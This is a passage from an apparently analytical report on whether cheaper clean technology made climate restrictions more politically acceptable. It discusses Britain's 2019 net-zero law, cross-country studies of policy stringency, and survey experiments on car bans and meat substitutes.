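The best evidence that falling costs mattered comes from Britain, where the government's official advisers published a cost estimate before Parliament voted. *Net Zero* (Millar 2019), a presentation for the Committee on Climate Change, compares that estimate with those for two earlier targets.

| Year | Target for 2050, compared with 1990 | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
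| 2003 | 60% cut in carbon dioxide | 0.5–2% of GDP |
| 2008 | 80% cut in all greenhouse gases | 1–2% of GDP |
| 2019 | 100% cut in all greenhouse gases | 1–2% of GDP |

Millar summarises the trend as "more effort" for the "same cost" and illustrates it with charts of offshore wind and battery prices, which had fallen far below earlier projections.

Britain raised its target from 80% to 100%, and the estimated cost did not change. This resembles the case in the earlier worked example where voters will accept the old total cost but no more.

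The estimates are rough, though, since the cost could double from 1% of GDP to 2% and still be within the range. The 2003 figure also predates the committee, which Parliament created in 2008, and covers only carbon dioxide. Even so, it is some evidence against the claim. The bottom of the cost range had risen by the time Britain raised its target from 60% to 80% in 2008, so a tougher target evidently did not require a lower cost estimate.

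The committee thought that only some parts of net zero had become cheap. According to Carbon Brief's *In-depth* (2019), the committee's analysts found that fairly easy, low-cost measures would cut emissions by 77%. Adding everything else they considered realistic would bring the cut to 96%, and the last 4% depended on measures they called speculative. They expected savings in transport and the highest costs in buildings, industry, aviation, shipping and removing carbon dioxide from the air.

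The Climate Change Act lets ministers change the target only after significant developments in climate science or in European or international law or policy, so cost could not have been the legal reason for changing it. In 2016 the committee had advised that Britain would eventually need a tougher target but should not set one yet. On 8 October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, published a report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming. A week later the British, Scottish and Welsh governments asked the committee for new advice.

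The price of offshore wind had also dropped sharply in the 2017 auction. The date of the ministers' request suggests that they were responding to the IPCC. But they also asked what net zero would cost, and the committee could have recommended a weaker target if the cost had been much higher. Cheap wind may therefore have influenced the committee's advice more than the decision to ask for it.

### How ministers used the figure

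Campaigners quickly saw that the estimate would be useful. On the day of the committee's advice, the environmental think tank E3G called the estimate the "killer fact" in *Climate action the time is now*. E3G added that costs had fallen sharply after governments backed the technologies, so earlier policy had helped to produce the low estimate.

Chris Skidmore, the energy minister, presented the new target to the House of Commons on 24 June 2019, in a debate limited to 90 minutes. He argued that it was necessary, feasible and affordable, and that falling costs kept it within "the same cost envelope" that Parliament had accepted for the 80% target. Several MPs were not satisfied, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2019), a site that republishes parliamentary records. Graham Stringer, a Labour member, asked why the government had published no impact assessment. Skidmore replied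 that the law did not require one for the target itself, and that the government would assess costs when it set each carbon budget, a five-year limit on national emissions. Kemi Badenoch, a Conservative, said some of her constituents were "rightly sceptical about the costs".

Two days later Lord Henley made the same case in the House of Lords, in nearly the same words, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament. During the debate, Baroness Brown of Cambridge, a member of the committee, told the Lords that they were agreeing to "a new target, not a new cost". Lord Grantchester, for Labour, supported the target but proposed an amendment regretting that the government had given so little detail about how to meet it. Skidmore signed the order that day. The operative part of the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Climate Change Act 2008 (2050 Target Amendment) Order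 2019* (2019) replaces "80%" with "100%".

Ministers clearly found the cost figure helpful, but they might well have got the target through Parliament without it. Carbon Brief reports that 191 MPs and 53 members of the Lords had already signalled support for net zero when the committee published its advice. Public concern about climate change was at its highest for at least a decade, Britain wanted to host COP26, and the deadlock over Brexit had left Parliament with little else to pass. Rutter, in *Net zero target should not be slipped through without proper debate*, credits the Extinction Rebellion protests with raising interest in the subject and describes Theresa May as "a prime minister in search of a legacy".

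Later estimates of the cost are lower still. *The Seventh Carbon Budget* (2025), from what is now called the Climate Change Committee, puts the net cost at about 0.2% of GDP a year on average between 2025 and 2050, with net savings by around 2040. That is a fifth to a tenth of the range Skidmore quoted in 2019, but the figures aren't directly comparable. His range was for the single year 2050, whereas the new figure is an average over 26 years. The committee had also updated its methods and no longer counted money that Britain had already spent.

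The political argument continued after the lower estimate. In March 2026 the Climate Change Committee published more detail because critics had challenged its figures and people had misunderstood some of its assumptions. Its *Supplementary analysis of the Seventh Carbon Budget* (2026) gives the average cost as about £4 billion a year, compared with making no further emission cuts. The cost ranges from 0% to 0.5% of GDP, depending on assumptions about factors such as fuel prices and equipment costs.

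### Scientists, campaigners and UN summits

Britain is only one country, and its law gives ministers an official adviser to quote. Van Coppenolle and colleagues explain the worldwide spread of net-zero pledges differently. They treat net zero as an international norm, a shared standard of how governments ought to behave, and argue that it spread through persuasion and peer pressure.

In their account, scientists supplied the idea of net zero. The IPCC's 2014 assessment established the concept of a global carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide that people can emit before warming passes a given level. If that total is fixed, net emissions must eventually reach zero, though governments can argue about when.

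Campaigners then turned this into a demand. In 2013 Farhana Yamin, a veteran climate negotiator, began to promote net zero as a goal for the coming UN agreement. She thought politicians and the public would understand it more easily than the difference between 1.5°C and 2°C of warming. A net-zero goal also avoided old disputes about which year to measure cuts from, and reduced the question of fairness to how soon each country should reach it. Yamin helped form an informal network of mostly female negotiators and advocates who called themselves the Lionesses, including Laurence Tubiana, France's special representative for the 2015 Paris talks.

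The Paris Agreement committed governments to balance emissions and removals in the second half of the century, though negotiators took out the words "net zero". The summary of the IPCC's 2018 report, which government delegates approved line by line, said that staying within 1.5°C would require net zero carbon dioxide by around 2050. A year later, the Climate Ambition Alliance had 66 governments, about a third of the parties to the UN climate convention. Earlier studies had found that other norms tend to spread rapidly after about a third of countries adopt them.

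The IPCC report and peer pressure explain the timing of the pledges much better than technology costs do. Clean technology prices fell gradually through the 2010s, but most countries pledged within a few years of the report. Peer pressure is also a more natural explanation for the 2021 pledges of Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Russia, since cheap alternatives to oil and gas threaten their exports.

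However, Van Coppenolle and colleagues did not test their explanation against falling costs. They applied an existing theory of norms to a new case and left the causes of individual pledges to future research. Falling clean technology prices could have made governments more willing to listen. A finance minister who agreed with the IPCC could promise net zero with less worry about the cost in 2019 than in 2009.

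Green, Hale and Arceo (2024), in *The net zero wave*, collected data on when countries and the world's largest listed companies adopted targets between 2015 and 2023, and on how robust the targets were, judged by whether they followed good practice, such as setting interim goals. The timing of both national and company pledges closely followed international campaigns for them, especially the UN's. On average, companies pledged before countries, so most were probably not just copying a target their own government had already set.

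### Why companies in different sectors pledged alike

Green and colleagues found no significant differences between sectors in when companies pledged or how robust their targets were. This is hard to explain by cost alone. By 2019 a power company could replace coal with wind and solar at a competitive price, while a steelmaker or an airline had no cheap substitute. If low costs led companies to pledge, power companies should have pledged earlier and set more robust targets.

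Cost may still have mattered, because a target for 2050 depends on what technology will cost by then, not on what it costs today. Executives who had watched solar power get cheaper for a decade may have expected clean steel to do the same. Dietz and Hastreiter discuss the related idea that a company can announce a long-term target and put off expensive decisions until low-carbon technology costs less or government policy is clearer.

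Offsets could also hide differences in cost between sectors. An airline and a power company can make the same pledge if both plan to buy offsets for the emissions they can't easily cut, even if the airline has no clean aircraft. A finding of no significant difference also doesn't prove that the sectors were identical, since small differences are hard to detect.

These answers are reasonable, but if companies can pledge net zero whatever their clean technology costs, the spread of such pledges can't show that cheap technology makes people accept limits on emissions.

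The national data raise a similar difficulty. Countries that pledged early tended to start with more robust targets than countries that pledged late, even though the late adopters could count on cheaper technology. Probably the most committed governments went first, and some that followed mainly wanted to be seen joining. The later coal pledges, by contrast, were about as ambitious as the early ones.

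### From pledges to restrictions

A net-zero pledge is a promise about a country's total emissions in a distant year. The pledge itself doesn't close a power station or raise the price of petrol. A government has to impose a restriction to do either, which gives the people who pay for it a reason to object.

Even the British target, which is legally binding, restricts nobody outside government. Lord Henley told the Lords that the order placed no direct burden on any body except central government, and Skidmore gave much the same reason for the lack of an impact assessment. Parliament could therefore approve net zero after 90 minutes of debate in the Commons, without deciding who would have to replace a boiler or fly less.

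Most other pledges had less legal force. Of the 146 countries that Van Coppenolle and colleagues counted in May 2022, 35 had put their target into law, 44 had put it in a policy document, and 66 had only declared or proposed it. Large emitters were more likely to have gone beyond a declaration by then. According to Net Zero Tracker, targets in law or policy documents covered 65% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in June 2022, up from 10% in December 2020.

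A net-zero target in a policy document may have no plan for meeting it. ECIU found in October 2021 that only 5 of the 18 G20 members with targets had clear plans for reaching them. In 2022, fewer than a fifth of national, regional and city targets met the minimum standards of Race to Zero, a UN campaign, and more than three-quarters of the governments with these targets did not make clear whether they would use offsets (Net Zero Tracker). Hale (2023) reports that only 5–10% of net-zero targets had every feature of a robust one, such as a legal basis, a plan and limits on offsets.

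Company pledges were not much firmer. Of the 702 companies with targets in June 2022, 246 had a published plan, immediate measures to cut emissions and annual reporting (Blavatnik School of Government's *Net Zero Tracker report finds major credibility gaps remain*). About half included the target in a strategy document or annual report, according to the Data-Driven EnviroLab, a research group. Many had no goal for any year before 2050 (Inquirer's *Report casts doubt on net-zero emissions pledges by big global companies*).

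Dietz and Hastreiter tested whether companies cut emissions after they pledged. They matched companies that had pledged with similar ones that had not yet done so, and compared their changes in emissions. In the matched sample of 960 companies, they found no statistically significant effect in the first few years. Most estimates suggested lower emissions, but they were too uncertain to distinguish a modest cut from none. A smaller set of about 200 large emitters showed a clearer fall in emissions per unit of output. However, the companies that later pledged were already on a different path three years before pledging, which makes it hard to attribute the fall to the pledge.

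Britain's net-zero pledge in 2019 went well beyond its restrictions on emissions. Lord Grantchester told the Lords that the government was on course to exceed its carbon budget for 2023–2027 by about 7% and the one for 2028–2032 by about 13%. The government had set both budgets to meet its earlier target of an 80% cut by 2050. When ministers asked the Committee on Climate Change for advice on net zero, they described these budgets as "out of scope", so they were considering a stricter limit for 2050 but not for the next decade, when they might have to enforce it.

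The case of petrol cars better supports the view that cheap technology leads to restrictions. The committee calculated that ending sales of new petrol and diesel cars in 2030 rather than 2040, the government's date, would save Britain money, because electric cars would soon be cheaper to buy and run. When MPs pressed Skidmore for an earlier date, he said the change had to be "sustainable" and offered no new one. In November 2020 the government chose 2030. A sales ban binds carmakers directly, and falling battery costs had made it easier to defend. But the net-zero law had also given ministers a reason to act, so the two influences are hard to separate.

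The law's role here suggests how pledges can matter even if governments give up little to make them. Van Coppenolle and colleagues argue that governments which pledge only to look good may end up bound by their pledges, because campaigners and courts can hold them to their word. Some governments have since abandoned or weakened their pledges anyway. Britain's was still setting interim limits in June 2026, when it proposed a carbon budget for 2038–2042 that would cut emissions by about 87%. In *Energy security, jobs and investment boost through climate action*, it justified the proposal largely by the need to escape volatile fossil fuel prices, after the war in Iran caused the second price shock in five years.

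## Statistical tests of whether falling costs caused stricter policy

Hundreds of studies have measured how energy prices and policy affect clean-energy patents, according to Grubb and colleagues. Very few have examined whether cheaper technology makes policy stricter. In *Technology as a driver of climate and energy politics*, Schmidt and Sewerin (2017) of ETH Zurich reported that systematic empirical work on this question was largely lacking, which they blamed on a gap between disciplines. Environmental economists usually take policy as given, while political scientists who study policy change often know little about technological change. In a later doctoral thesis at the same university, Schmid described several ways technological change can affect politics, but his main aim was to build theory.

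Schmidt and Sewerin think innovation was a decisive reason for the success of the 2015 Paris talks. When clean energy was expensive, they argue, negotiators were dividing up a burden, and each wanted a small national target. As it got cheaper, governments saw a chance to create industries and jobs. This is plausible, but they don't test it. It also only partly supports the claim about restrictions. In their account, Paris replaced negotiated emission targets with plans that countries write for themselves, and those plans rely on many policies that promote clean technology. Cheaper technology may therefore have led governments towards more innovation policy and away from binding limits.

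### Why a simple correlation proves little

Low costs and strict policy could appear together even if no government had responded to costs, because strict policy could lower costs or a third factor could cause both. *The political logics of clean energy transitions*, a 2018 study of North American and European cases, argues that politics affects both the cost of clean technology and how much of it gets built.

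Researchers often deal with such problems by using a large sample, but there are fewer than 200 countries, and good policy records cover only about 50 of them. Many of those countries also set policy jointly. When the EU agreed in 2003 to set up its carbon market, all its members committed to a carbon price at once.

Researchers also disagree about how to measure stringency, and the earlier worked example showed that the same policy can look stricter or weaker depending on the measure. Leipprand, Flachsland and Pahle (2020), in *Starting low, reaching high?*, judge a policy by how ambitious its target is, how many gases, sectors and countries it covers, and whether its design makes it likely to meet the target. They applied these criteria to the EU's carbon market and its renewable energy directive, using documents and 19 interviews. They concluded that earlier policies had helped later ones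 become stricter, partly through cost controls and compensation for reluctant governments and companies. But they had chosen two policies where they expected to find this effect, and their method requires too much judgement to repeat easily for 50 countries.

### What the indices count

The OECD publishes the most detailed index of climate policy stringency, which covers 50 countries from 1990 to 2023. *The Climate Actions and Policies Measurement Framework* (OECD, 2025) explains how the OECD scores each of 130 policy variables, such as a tax rate or an emission limit, from 0 to 10. For carbon taxes, for instance, the OECD ranks the rates in all countries and years together. The highest tenth get 10, the next tenth get 9, and a country without a tax gets 0. The OECD then uses unweighted averages to combine the 130 variables into 56 policies, and the policies into broader groups.

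The main problem with using the index here is that it mixes restrictions with innovation policy. It counts feed-in tariffs (guaranteed prices for renewable power), climate targets and treaty membership. A government can therefore raise its score by subsidising solar panels without limiting anyone's emissions. Researchers can avoid this problem by using the OECD's labels to separate taxes and emissions trading from subsidies.

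The scores also show how a policy ranks, not how much it achieves. The OECD warns that a low carbon tax in an emerging economy with many cheap ways to cut emissions may cut them more than a high tax in a rich country. A policy that a country either has or lacks scores 10 if the country has it. A country's overall score also depends on the averaging method. Sector-specific policies make up 36 of the 56, so they get 64% of the weight if each policy counts equally, but a third if each of the three main groups does.

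Climate policy action, as this index measures it, grew by an average of 10% a year between 2010 and 2021, according to the OECD's *Climate Action Monitor*. In 2024 it grew by only 1%, and the OECD's *The Climate Action Monitor 2025* (2025) dates the slowdown to 2022. Solar panels got much cheaper between 2022 and 2024, so growth should have sped up if cheaper technology quickly led to stricter policy. The comparison is crude, since governments may take years to respond and were dealing with an energy crisis at the time, but it counts against a fast, automatic link.

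The Climate Policy Database, which the NewClimate Institute helps to maintain, records which kinds of policy each country has and which sectors they cover. It does not score stringency on a common scale, so a simple count of its policies gives a mild efficiency standard the same weight as a severe one. The Inclusive Forum on Carbon Mitigation Approaches (IFCMA) publishes a newer database with the same name. AFED's *New Climate Policy Database maps mitigation policies across the 60 IFCMA countries* (2025) reports that the first edition of this newer database contains about 1,600 policy instruments and validated data for 38 countries.

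### Does carbon pricing come last?

In the IMF working paper *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing* (2022), Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff used the older database to look for policy sequencing in the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters. They left out several pioneers of carbon pricing, including Norway, Sweden, Finland and Denmark, because of incomplete records.

They sorted 72 categories of policy into seven broad types and treated carbon pricing as an eighth. The seven are regulation, subsidies and other financial incentives, information and education, "policy support" (mainly strategies and targets), research and development, voluntary agreements, and public procurement and investment. They also grouped policies into five economic sectors, plus a general one for policies not specific to any sector. A country's score is the number of combinations of type and sector it has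 used, from 0 to 48.

They compared the policy types two at a time to find the usual order. In the United States, for example, regulation came before voluntary agreements in three sectors, and the two began in the same year in the other three, so regulation counts as earlier. In 12 of the 15 sampled countries that had a national carbon price by the end of 2020, carbon pricing came after all seven other types. On average, it followed other policies by about 5 years in the EU, 10 in Switzerland, 13 in Japan and 18 in Canada.

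The rest of the order fits the theory less well. Across all countries and sectors, regulation came first, subsidies second and research support sixth. Regulation includes efficiency and emission standards, which are restrictions. So governments tended to start with both restrictions and subsidies and add carbon pricing later, rather than make technology cheap before restricting emissions.

Carbon pricing may also come last partly because of how the researchers defined the policy types. Regulation covers many kinds of rule, so a government has many chances to adopt one early, whereas carbon pricing is one narrow category. Governments would therefore tend to adopt carbon pricing late even if they adopted policies in random order.

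The researchers also compared each country that adopted a carbon price with a randomly chosen country that had not yet adopted one, and repeated the comparison 1,000 times. Adopters had used 11.12 more combinations on average, a statistically significant difference. They had used an average of 29.5 combinations when they adopted a carbon price, while countries that still had no carbon price at the end of 2020 had used an average of 23.9.

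Matching normally pairs similar countries, but random pairing can put a rich European country with a poor oil exporter. In a separate regression, the link between the number of policies and carbon pricing became smaller and less significant as the researchers controlled for more national characteristics. Some of the difference therefore probably reflects the characteristics of countries that adopt many climate policies of all kinds.

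Countries with larger policy portfolios also tended to start with higher average carbon prices across the whole economy. That would fit the idea that early policies make stricter ones possible, but the result depends on which countries the regression includes. Five of the 15 adopters (Germany, France, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom) got their carbon price through the same EU decision, so the sample contains only 11 separate decisions.

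None of this measures the effect of cheap technology, because the data cover earlier policies but not technology costs. The control variables are income, education, control of corruption, political globalisation and fossil fuel reserves, which the researchers chose with the help of earlier international studies of who adopts carbon prices. Governments may also have planned the order of their policies in advance. A government that intends to tax carbon in ten years has a good reason to subsidise wind farms now, in which case the planned tax causes the subsidy. Linsenmeier and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and do not claim that the relationship is necessarily causal.

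They also found that countries that adopted carbon pricing more recently did so with smaller policy portfolios, after allowing for national characteristics. Canada's portfolio when it adopted a carbon price was much smaller than France's had been in 2003. Cheaper emission cuts could explain why later adopters needed less preparation. But countries also copy one another, and a government may need less preparation if it can point to a working carbon market abroad.

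### Inventions and pollution rules

In the study closest to this question, *Trade, Technology, and the Environment*, Lovely and Popp (2008) recorded when each of 45 countries first limited coal power plants' emissions of sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, which cause acid rain and smog. Countries that first adopted limits after 1980 were generally much poorer at the time than the pioneers had been when they adopted theirs. Lovely and Popp's explanation is that the pioneers' rules led companies to develop pollution-control equipment, which other countries could then import.

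The study measured the available technology by counting patents on the relevant equipment. It used a hazard regression, which estimates how likely a country without a rule is to adopt one in a given year. Other things being equal, developing countries that were more open to trade, and so had easier access to the technology, regulated earlier. But openness also gave manufacturers more reason to oppose a rule, because those facing foreign competition can't easily pass on higher electricity prices to their customers. Election years and the quality of a country's own coal also affected adoption.

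This is better evidence for the claim than the sequencing study, because it compares actual emission limits with the technology for meeting them. Reverse causation is also less of a problem, since countries that import equipment did little to cause its invention. Shared causes are harder to exclude, because the stock of patents grew over the same decades as public concern about pollution. The study relies on differences in trade to separate their effects.

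The result may not apply to solar power. Equipment that cleans a coal plant's exhaust always costs the owner money. A lower price makes a rule requiring it less expensive to follow, but few plants install the equipment without one. Solar power can become cheaper than coal power, and then a government can argue that it no longer needs a rule.

Carrión-Flores and Innes (2007), in *Does Induced Innovation Create an Environmental Policy Multiplier?*, tried to measure both the effect of environmental innovation on the strictness of policy and the reverse. They followed 127 American manufacturing industries from 1989 to 2002, counting each industry's environmental patents and using its toxic emissions as a proxy for the strictness of its rules. To isolate the effect of environmental patents on emissions, they used each industry's other patents, because companies that invent a lot in general tend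 to produce environmental inventions too, while their other inventions should not directly change emissions. To isolate the effect of emissions on environmental patents, they used past enforcement of clean-air laws, which should affect inventions only through its effect on emissions.

Carrión-Flores and Innes found that one average year of environmental patenting lowered an industry's emissions by 3.8% in the long run, and that an expected 1% cut in emissions led to about 0.49% more patents. Both effects were statistically significant, but they reinforced each other only slightly. In a simulation of a permanent 1% tightening, emissions eventually fell by a further 2.74%, and the extra inventions accounted for only about 0.2 percentage points of that.

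Carrión-Flores and Innes use emissions to measure how strict the rules are, reasoning that companies won't make costly cuts unless the government requires them. This is the study's weak point, because an invention can make a cut profitable, and emissions then fall without any change in the law. In 2007 they called innovation an important driver of American environmental policy. The published version, *Environmental innovation and environmental performance* (Carrion-Flores and Innes, 2010), adds two years of data and calls innovation an important driver of emission reductions, which is closer to what they measured.

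### Argentina, Indonesia and Mexico

By 2020, solar and wind power were much cheaper than governments had expected when they prepared their targets for Paris, and those targets were due for revision by the end of the year. Researchers could therefore see whether planners would use the savings to set more ambitious targets. In *Decreasing costs of renewables* (2020), Eckstein, Kurdziel and colleagues calculated how much more renewable power Argentina, Indonesia and Mexico could each build for the same money, then discussed the results with people involved in energy and climate policy.

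The savings could have lowered Argentina's 2030 emissions target from 369 million tonnes to between 351 and 356 million, according to Fraunhofer ISI's project web page, *Decreasing costs of renewables*. NewClimate Institute's *Decreasing costs of renewables in Argentina* (2020) estimates that renewables could have supplied 38–43% of the country's electricity by 2030, compared with about 25% under existing law. Mexico could have promised a 23.5% emission cut instead of 22% at no extra cost, according to the project's technical report on Mexico, also titled *Decreasing costs of renewables*.

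Fraunhofer ISI's *Falling costs for renewables do not automatically lead to increased climate protection* reports no sign that cheaper renewables were leading to stronger targets. It describes energy policy in the three countries as largely separate from climate policy, and in some cases at odds with it. Renewable projects often paid higher interest than fossil fuel projects, which cancelled out part of the fall in equipment prices. Power grids needed investment, support schemes kept changing, and fossil fuel companies lobbied successfully against renewables.

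These three countries have large fossil fuel industries, so they are a hard test of the claim. The project also ended in September 2020, before the deadline for new targets, and the researchers expected the argument for renewables to get stronger as costs kept falling. Still, their findings show how a low world price can fail to reach the local electricity market or the officials who set targets.

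The calculations also suggest that larger statistical studies could easily miss a real effect. If Mexico had used all its savings to cut emissions further, its target would have changed by only 1.5 percentage points. An index that sorts countries into tenths would probably not register a change that small.

### How much policy affects technology

There is much more evidence that policy drives innovation, although estimates of the effect vary. Carrión-Flores and Innes compare their figure of 0.49% with Brunnermeier and Cohen's earlier American estimate that a 1% rise in spending on pollution control led to only about 0.04% more environmental patents. They attribute the difference mainly to their use of emissions to measure strictness. Patents on CFC substitutes more than doubled after the Montreal Protocol, but the expected price increase was unusually large.

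The link between deployment and lower costs is more consistent. Grubb and colleagues found that costs fell as cumulative investment grew for almost every technology studied. Researchers continue to study how policy affects technology, as in *Climate policy reforms and the acceleration of solar and wind diffusion*, a 2026 Oxford working paper.

Large countries can change the world price of solar power, but small ones barely affect it. At IRENA's learning rate of 34%, a country whose policies increase the world's cumulative solar capacity by 1% lowers the installed cost by about 0.6%.

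### A test using sunshine

A better test could use the world price of solar panels and the amount of sun a country gets. A small country's climate policy can't change either of them, but together they largely determine when solar power becomes cheap there.

Suppose that a kilowatt of solar panels costs $200 a year to finance and maintain, and that this cost falls by 10% a year. The panels produce 2 megawatt-hours a year in a sunny country and 1 in a cloudy one, and coal power costs $60 per megawatt-hour in both.

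| Year | Solar power, sunny country | Solar power, cloudy country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 per MWh | $200 per MWh |
| 5 | $59 per MWh | $118 per MWh |
| 12 | $28 per MWh | $56 per MWh |

Solar power becomes cheaper than coal in year 5 in the sunny country and in year 12 in the cloudy one. If cheap technology leads to restrictions, the sunny country should tighten its emission limits sooner. The test has to use these dates rather than the percentage fall in solar costs, which is the same in both countries.

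With many countries, a researcher could estimate

S = a + g + bY + e

for each country and year. S is the stringency of restrictions, and Y is the number of years since solar became cheaper than coal, or zero if it has not. The term a is a constant for each country, which removes lasting differences such as political culture. The term g is a constant for each year, which removes anything that affects all countries equally, such as an IPCC report. The last term, e, is whatever remains unexplained. A positive b would mean that cheap solar leads to stricter limits. A negative b would mean that governments treat it as a reason not to bother.

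S should exclude subsidies and targets, which can be identified from the OECD's labels. The coal price should exclude carbon taxes, because otherwise strict policy would itself make solar look cheap. The sample should omit China, Germany, Japan and the United States, whose policies helped lower the world price of solar.

Sunny countries also tend to be poorer and to have faster-growing electricity demand, so the fairest comparisons would be between countries with similar incomes. If such comparisons are valid, sunny and cloudy countries should have tightened their limits at similar rates before solar was cheap anywhere. Sunshine should also not predict limits on pollution that solar power can't reduce, such as methane from cattle.

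Nobody appears to have published a test that uses sunshine to estimate the effect of costs on policy. Schmidt and Sewerin included renewable resources in the research agenda they proposed in 2017, and Lovely and Popp took a similar approach with access to trade instead of sunshine. Vinichenko and colleagues used local costs to compare coal pledges, but those costs depend partly on local policy. Using sunshine would avoid that problem.

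Even this test would miss a response that all governments made at the same time, because the constant for each year would absorb it. For example, b could be zero even if cheap solar helped prompt net-zero pledges worldwide. The OECD's index also covers mainly rich countries and large emerging economies, so it leaves out many of the poor, sunny countries that would make the comparison most informative.

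## What surveys and election studies show about voters

Survey experiments avoid many of the problems of comparing countries. Researchers show randomly assigned groups different information or different versions of a policy, so any difference in the groups' average answers comes from what they were shown or from chance. Researchers can therefore test directly whether voters accept a restriction more readily when a substitute is available.

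Governments appear to respond to public opinion. Anderson, Böhmelt and Ward (2017), in *Public opinion and environmental policy output*, found that between 1974 and 2015 European governments introduced more renewable energy policies when the environment became a higher priority for the public. But those policies promote clean power, and a voter who likes wind farms may still object to a ban on petrol cars.

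### Car bans with and without alternatives

Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues surveyed 40,680 people in 20 countries between March 2021 and March 2022 for *Fighting Climate Change* (2024). They asked about a ban on combustion-engine cars, and separately about the same ban if alternatives such as public transport were available. The table gives the share who supported each policy somewhat or strongly.

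| Respondents | Ban on combustion-engine cars | Same ban, with alternatives | Ban on polluting cars in city centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 high-income countries | 43% | 48% | 60% |
| France | 27% | 42% | 58% |
| Germany | 31% | 41% | 49% |
| United States | 42% | 47% | 50% |
| Canada | 46% | 46% | 60% |
| 8 middle-income countries | 64% | 68% | 71% |

Offering people another way to travel raised support for a ban on polluting cars by 5 percentage points on average in high-income countries, with large gains in France and Germany and none in Canada. Limiting the ban to city centres raised support by 17 points. People seem to care more about how much of their driving a ban would affect than about whether the government offers an alternative. But the same people answered all three questions, so this is a comparison of policies, not a randomised test, and none of the questions mentioned a cheaper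 electric car. The figures for middle-income countries are less reliable because people who answer online surveys there tend to be urban and well educated.

Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found that access to public transport was one of the strongest predictors of support for climate policy, even after controlling for town size. In every high-income country except the United States, regular drivers were less supportive. This fits the idea that people accept limits more easily when a substitute is available, although people who dislike driving may also choose to live near a railway station.

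In high-income countries, 40% of respondents expected high earners to gain from the car ban, 12% expected low earners to gain, and 15% expected their own household to gain. In China, India and Indonesia, half expected low earners to gain, and the same share expected high earners to gain.

The belief that one's own household would lose accounted for about 15% of the variation in support for the ban, a carbon tax with cash payments and a green infrastructure programme. The belief that low earners would lose accounted for another 8%. Concern about climate change mattered less, since most people were already worried about it. Some respondents may have disliked a policy first and then decided that it would cost them money. To check this, the researchers paid some participants in a separate American survey for correct answers about the policies, and the link between beliefs and support stayed much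 the same.

Cheaper electric cars could reduce the expected loss, but support for a ban can also grow without them. One randomly chosen group watched a five-minute video about the three policies, which included a warning that electric cars may cost more and have a shorter range. The video still increased support for the ban, though the effect was statistically significant in only seven of the 20 countries.

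The survey also suggests that voters are more likely to support a restriction when it funds innovation policy. In high-income countries, 63% supported a carbon tax that would fund subsidies for low-carbon technology, compared with 38% for one that would return the revenue equally to all households. Subsidies can therefore complement a carbon tax by making it more popular, even before the technology gets cheaper.

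### Help with the cost of cars and heating

An experiment with 1,777 Germans in early 2022 came closer to varying the cost of substitutes. Participants compared pairs of policy packages for phasing out combustion-engine cars, and other pairs for phasing out oil and gas heating. Each package combined a phase-out year, a rule or tax on buying the old technology, a rule or tax on using it, and some form of help with the change. A computer chose each part at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each one changed support for the package.

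Subsidies for clean alternatives, trade-in bonuses and similar help had the largest effects, raising support by up to 21 percentage points compared with no help. Fuel taxes lowered support by up to 13.5 points, and a complete ban on driving combustion-engine cars in city centres lowered it by 15. A generous subsidy could therefore offset most or all of the support lost to a restriction. This is good evidence that people prefer a package in which someone else pays part of the cost. It is weaker evidence of how a fall in market prices would affect support, because a subsidy also signals that the government is treating people fairly.

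Respondents were more willing to accept strict rules on heating than on cars, and on average they preferred to end fossil heating in 2030 rather than 2050. The survey began the day after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which probably made gas boilers less attractive. Homeowners and car users preferred later and weaker phase-outs. They are also the people who have to buy the replacements, which became important in the later dispute over Germany's heating law.

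### When a meat substitute weakens support for limits

Better meat substitutes might make people more willing to restrict animal farming, but they might also convince people that restrictions are unnecessary. *The Effects of Animal-Free Food Technology Awareness on Animal Farming Opposition* (Harris, 2020) found some evidence for the second effect. Harris assigned 1,502 American online workers to read one of four short articles. Two were about realistic substitutes (meat grown from animal cells and plant-based products that closely imitate meat), one was about simpler plant-based food, and one was about traffic data. Participants then answered five questions, including three about support for bans on animal farming, factory farming or slaughterhouses.

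Reading about realistic substitutes lowered opposition to animal farming by 0.17 on a five-point scale, equivalent to about one reader in six moving down a full point. The article about simpler plant-based food made no significant difference. Harris suggests that people may expect the new products to solve the problem without a ban, but he did not test this explanation. The articles also described products still in development, which do not make a ban easier to live with until people can buy them.

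How much people like the substitute also matters. In *The Impact of New Products on Ethical Beliefs*, Freitas-Groff, Macdonald and Vivalt (2024) asked 6,000 Americans to read about a conventional, plant-based or cell-grown meatball. Reading about the cell-grown meatball reduced moral concern about farming. Among its readers, concern was lower for those who also saw comments from other people calling it "disgusting" and "unnatural" than for those who did not. Announcing a substitute can therefore cause a backlash, which is weaker if people find the product appealing. The study measured moral beliefs, not support for bans, and many people disapprove of a practice without wanting to outlaw it.

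Price may not be the main objection to a meat tax. Douenne, Lee and Treich ran an experiment with 3,299 Californians on a meat tax that would return its revenue to the public. Telling participants that the tax was progressive (easier on poorer households) raised support, but telling them how it would affect their own finances did not. Opponents often cited freedom and fairness. A cheaper meat substitute does little to address the objection that the government should not influence what people eat.

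### People who already use the substitute

People who have bought an electric car, a heat pump or solar panels have less to lose from limits on fossil fuels, which could make them more likely to support those limits. But people who favour climate policy also tend to buy clean technology earlier than others, so greater support among owners would not by itself show that spreading the technology increases support for restrictions.

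Suppose 300 of 1,000 voters favour a ban on petrol cars, and 30% of them buy an electric car, compared with 10% of the other 700. Of the 160 electric car owners, 90 favour the ban, or 56%. Of the 840 people without an electric car, 210 favour it, or 25%. Owners are more than twice as likely to support the ban, even though buying the car didn't change anyone's mind.

Research on food has the same problem. Fesenfeld, Maier and colleagues (2023), in *How information, social norms, and experience with novel meat substitutes*, surveyed 2,590 people in China and the United States. Those who ate plant-based meat substitutes more often were more likely to support policies to reduce meat consumption, such as a meat tax or meat-free days in public canteens, even after the researchers accounted for diet, income, shopping habits and the eating habits of friends and family. But people who already dislike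 the meat industry may be more likely both to eat substitutes and to support these policies, and a survey cannot measure every such attitude.

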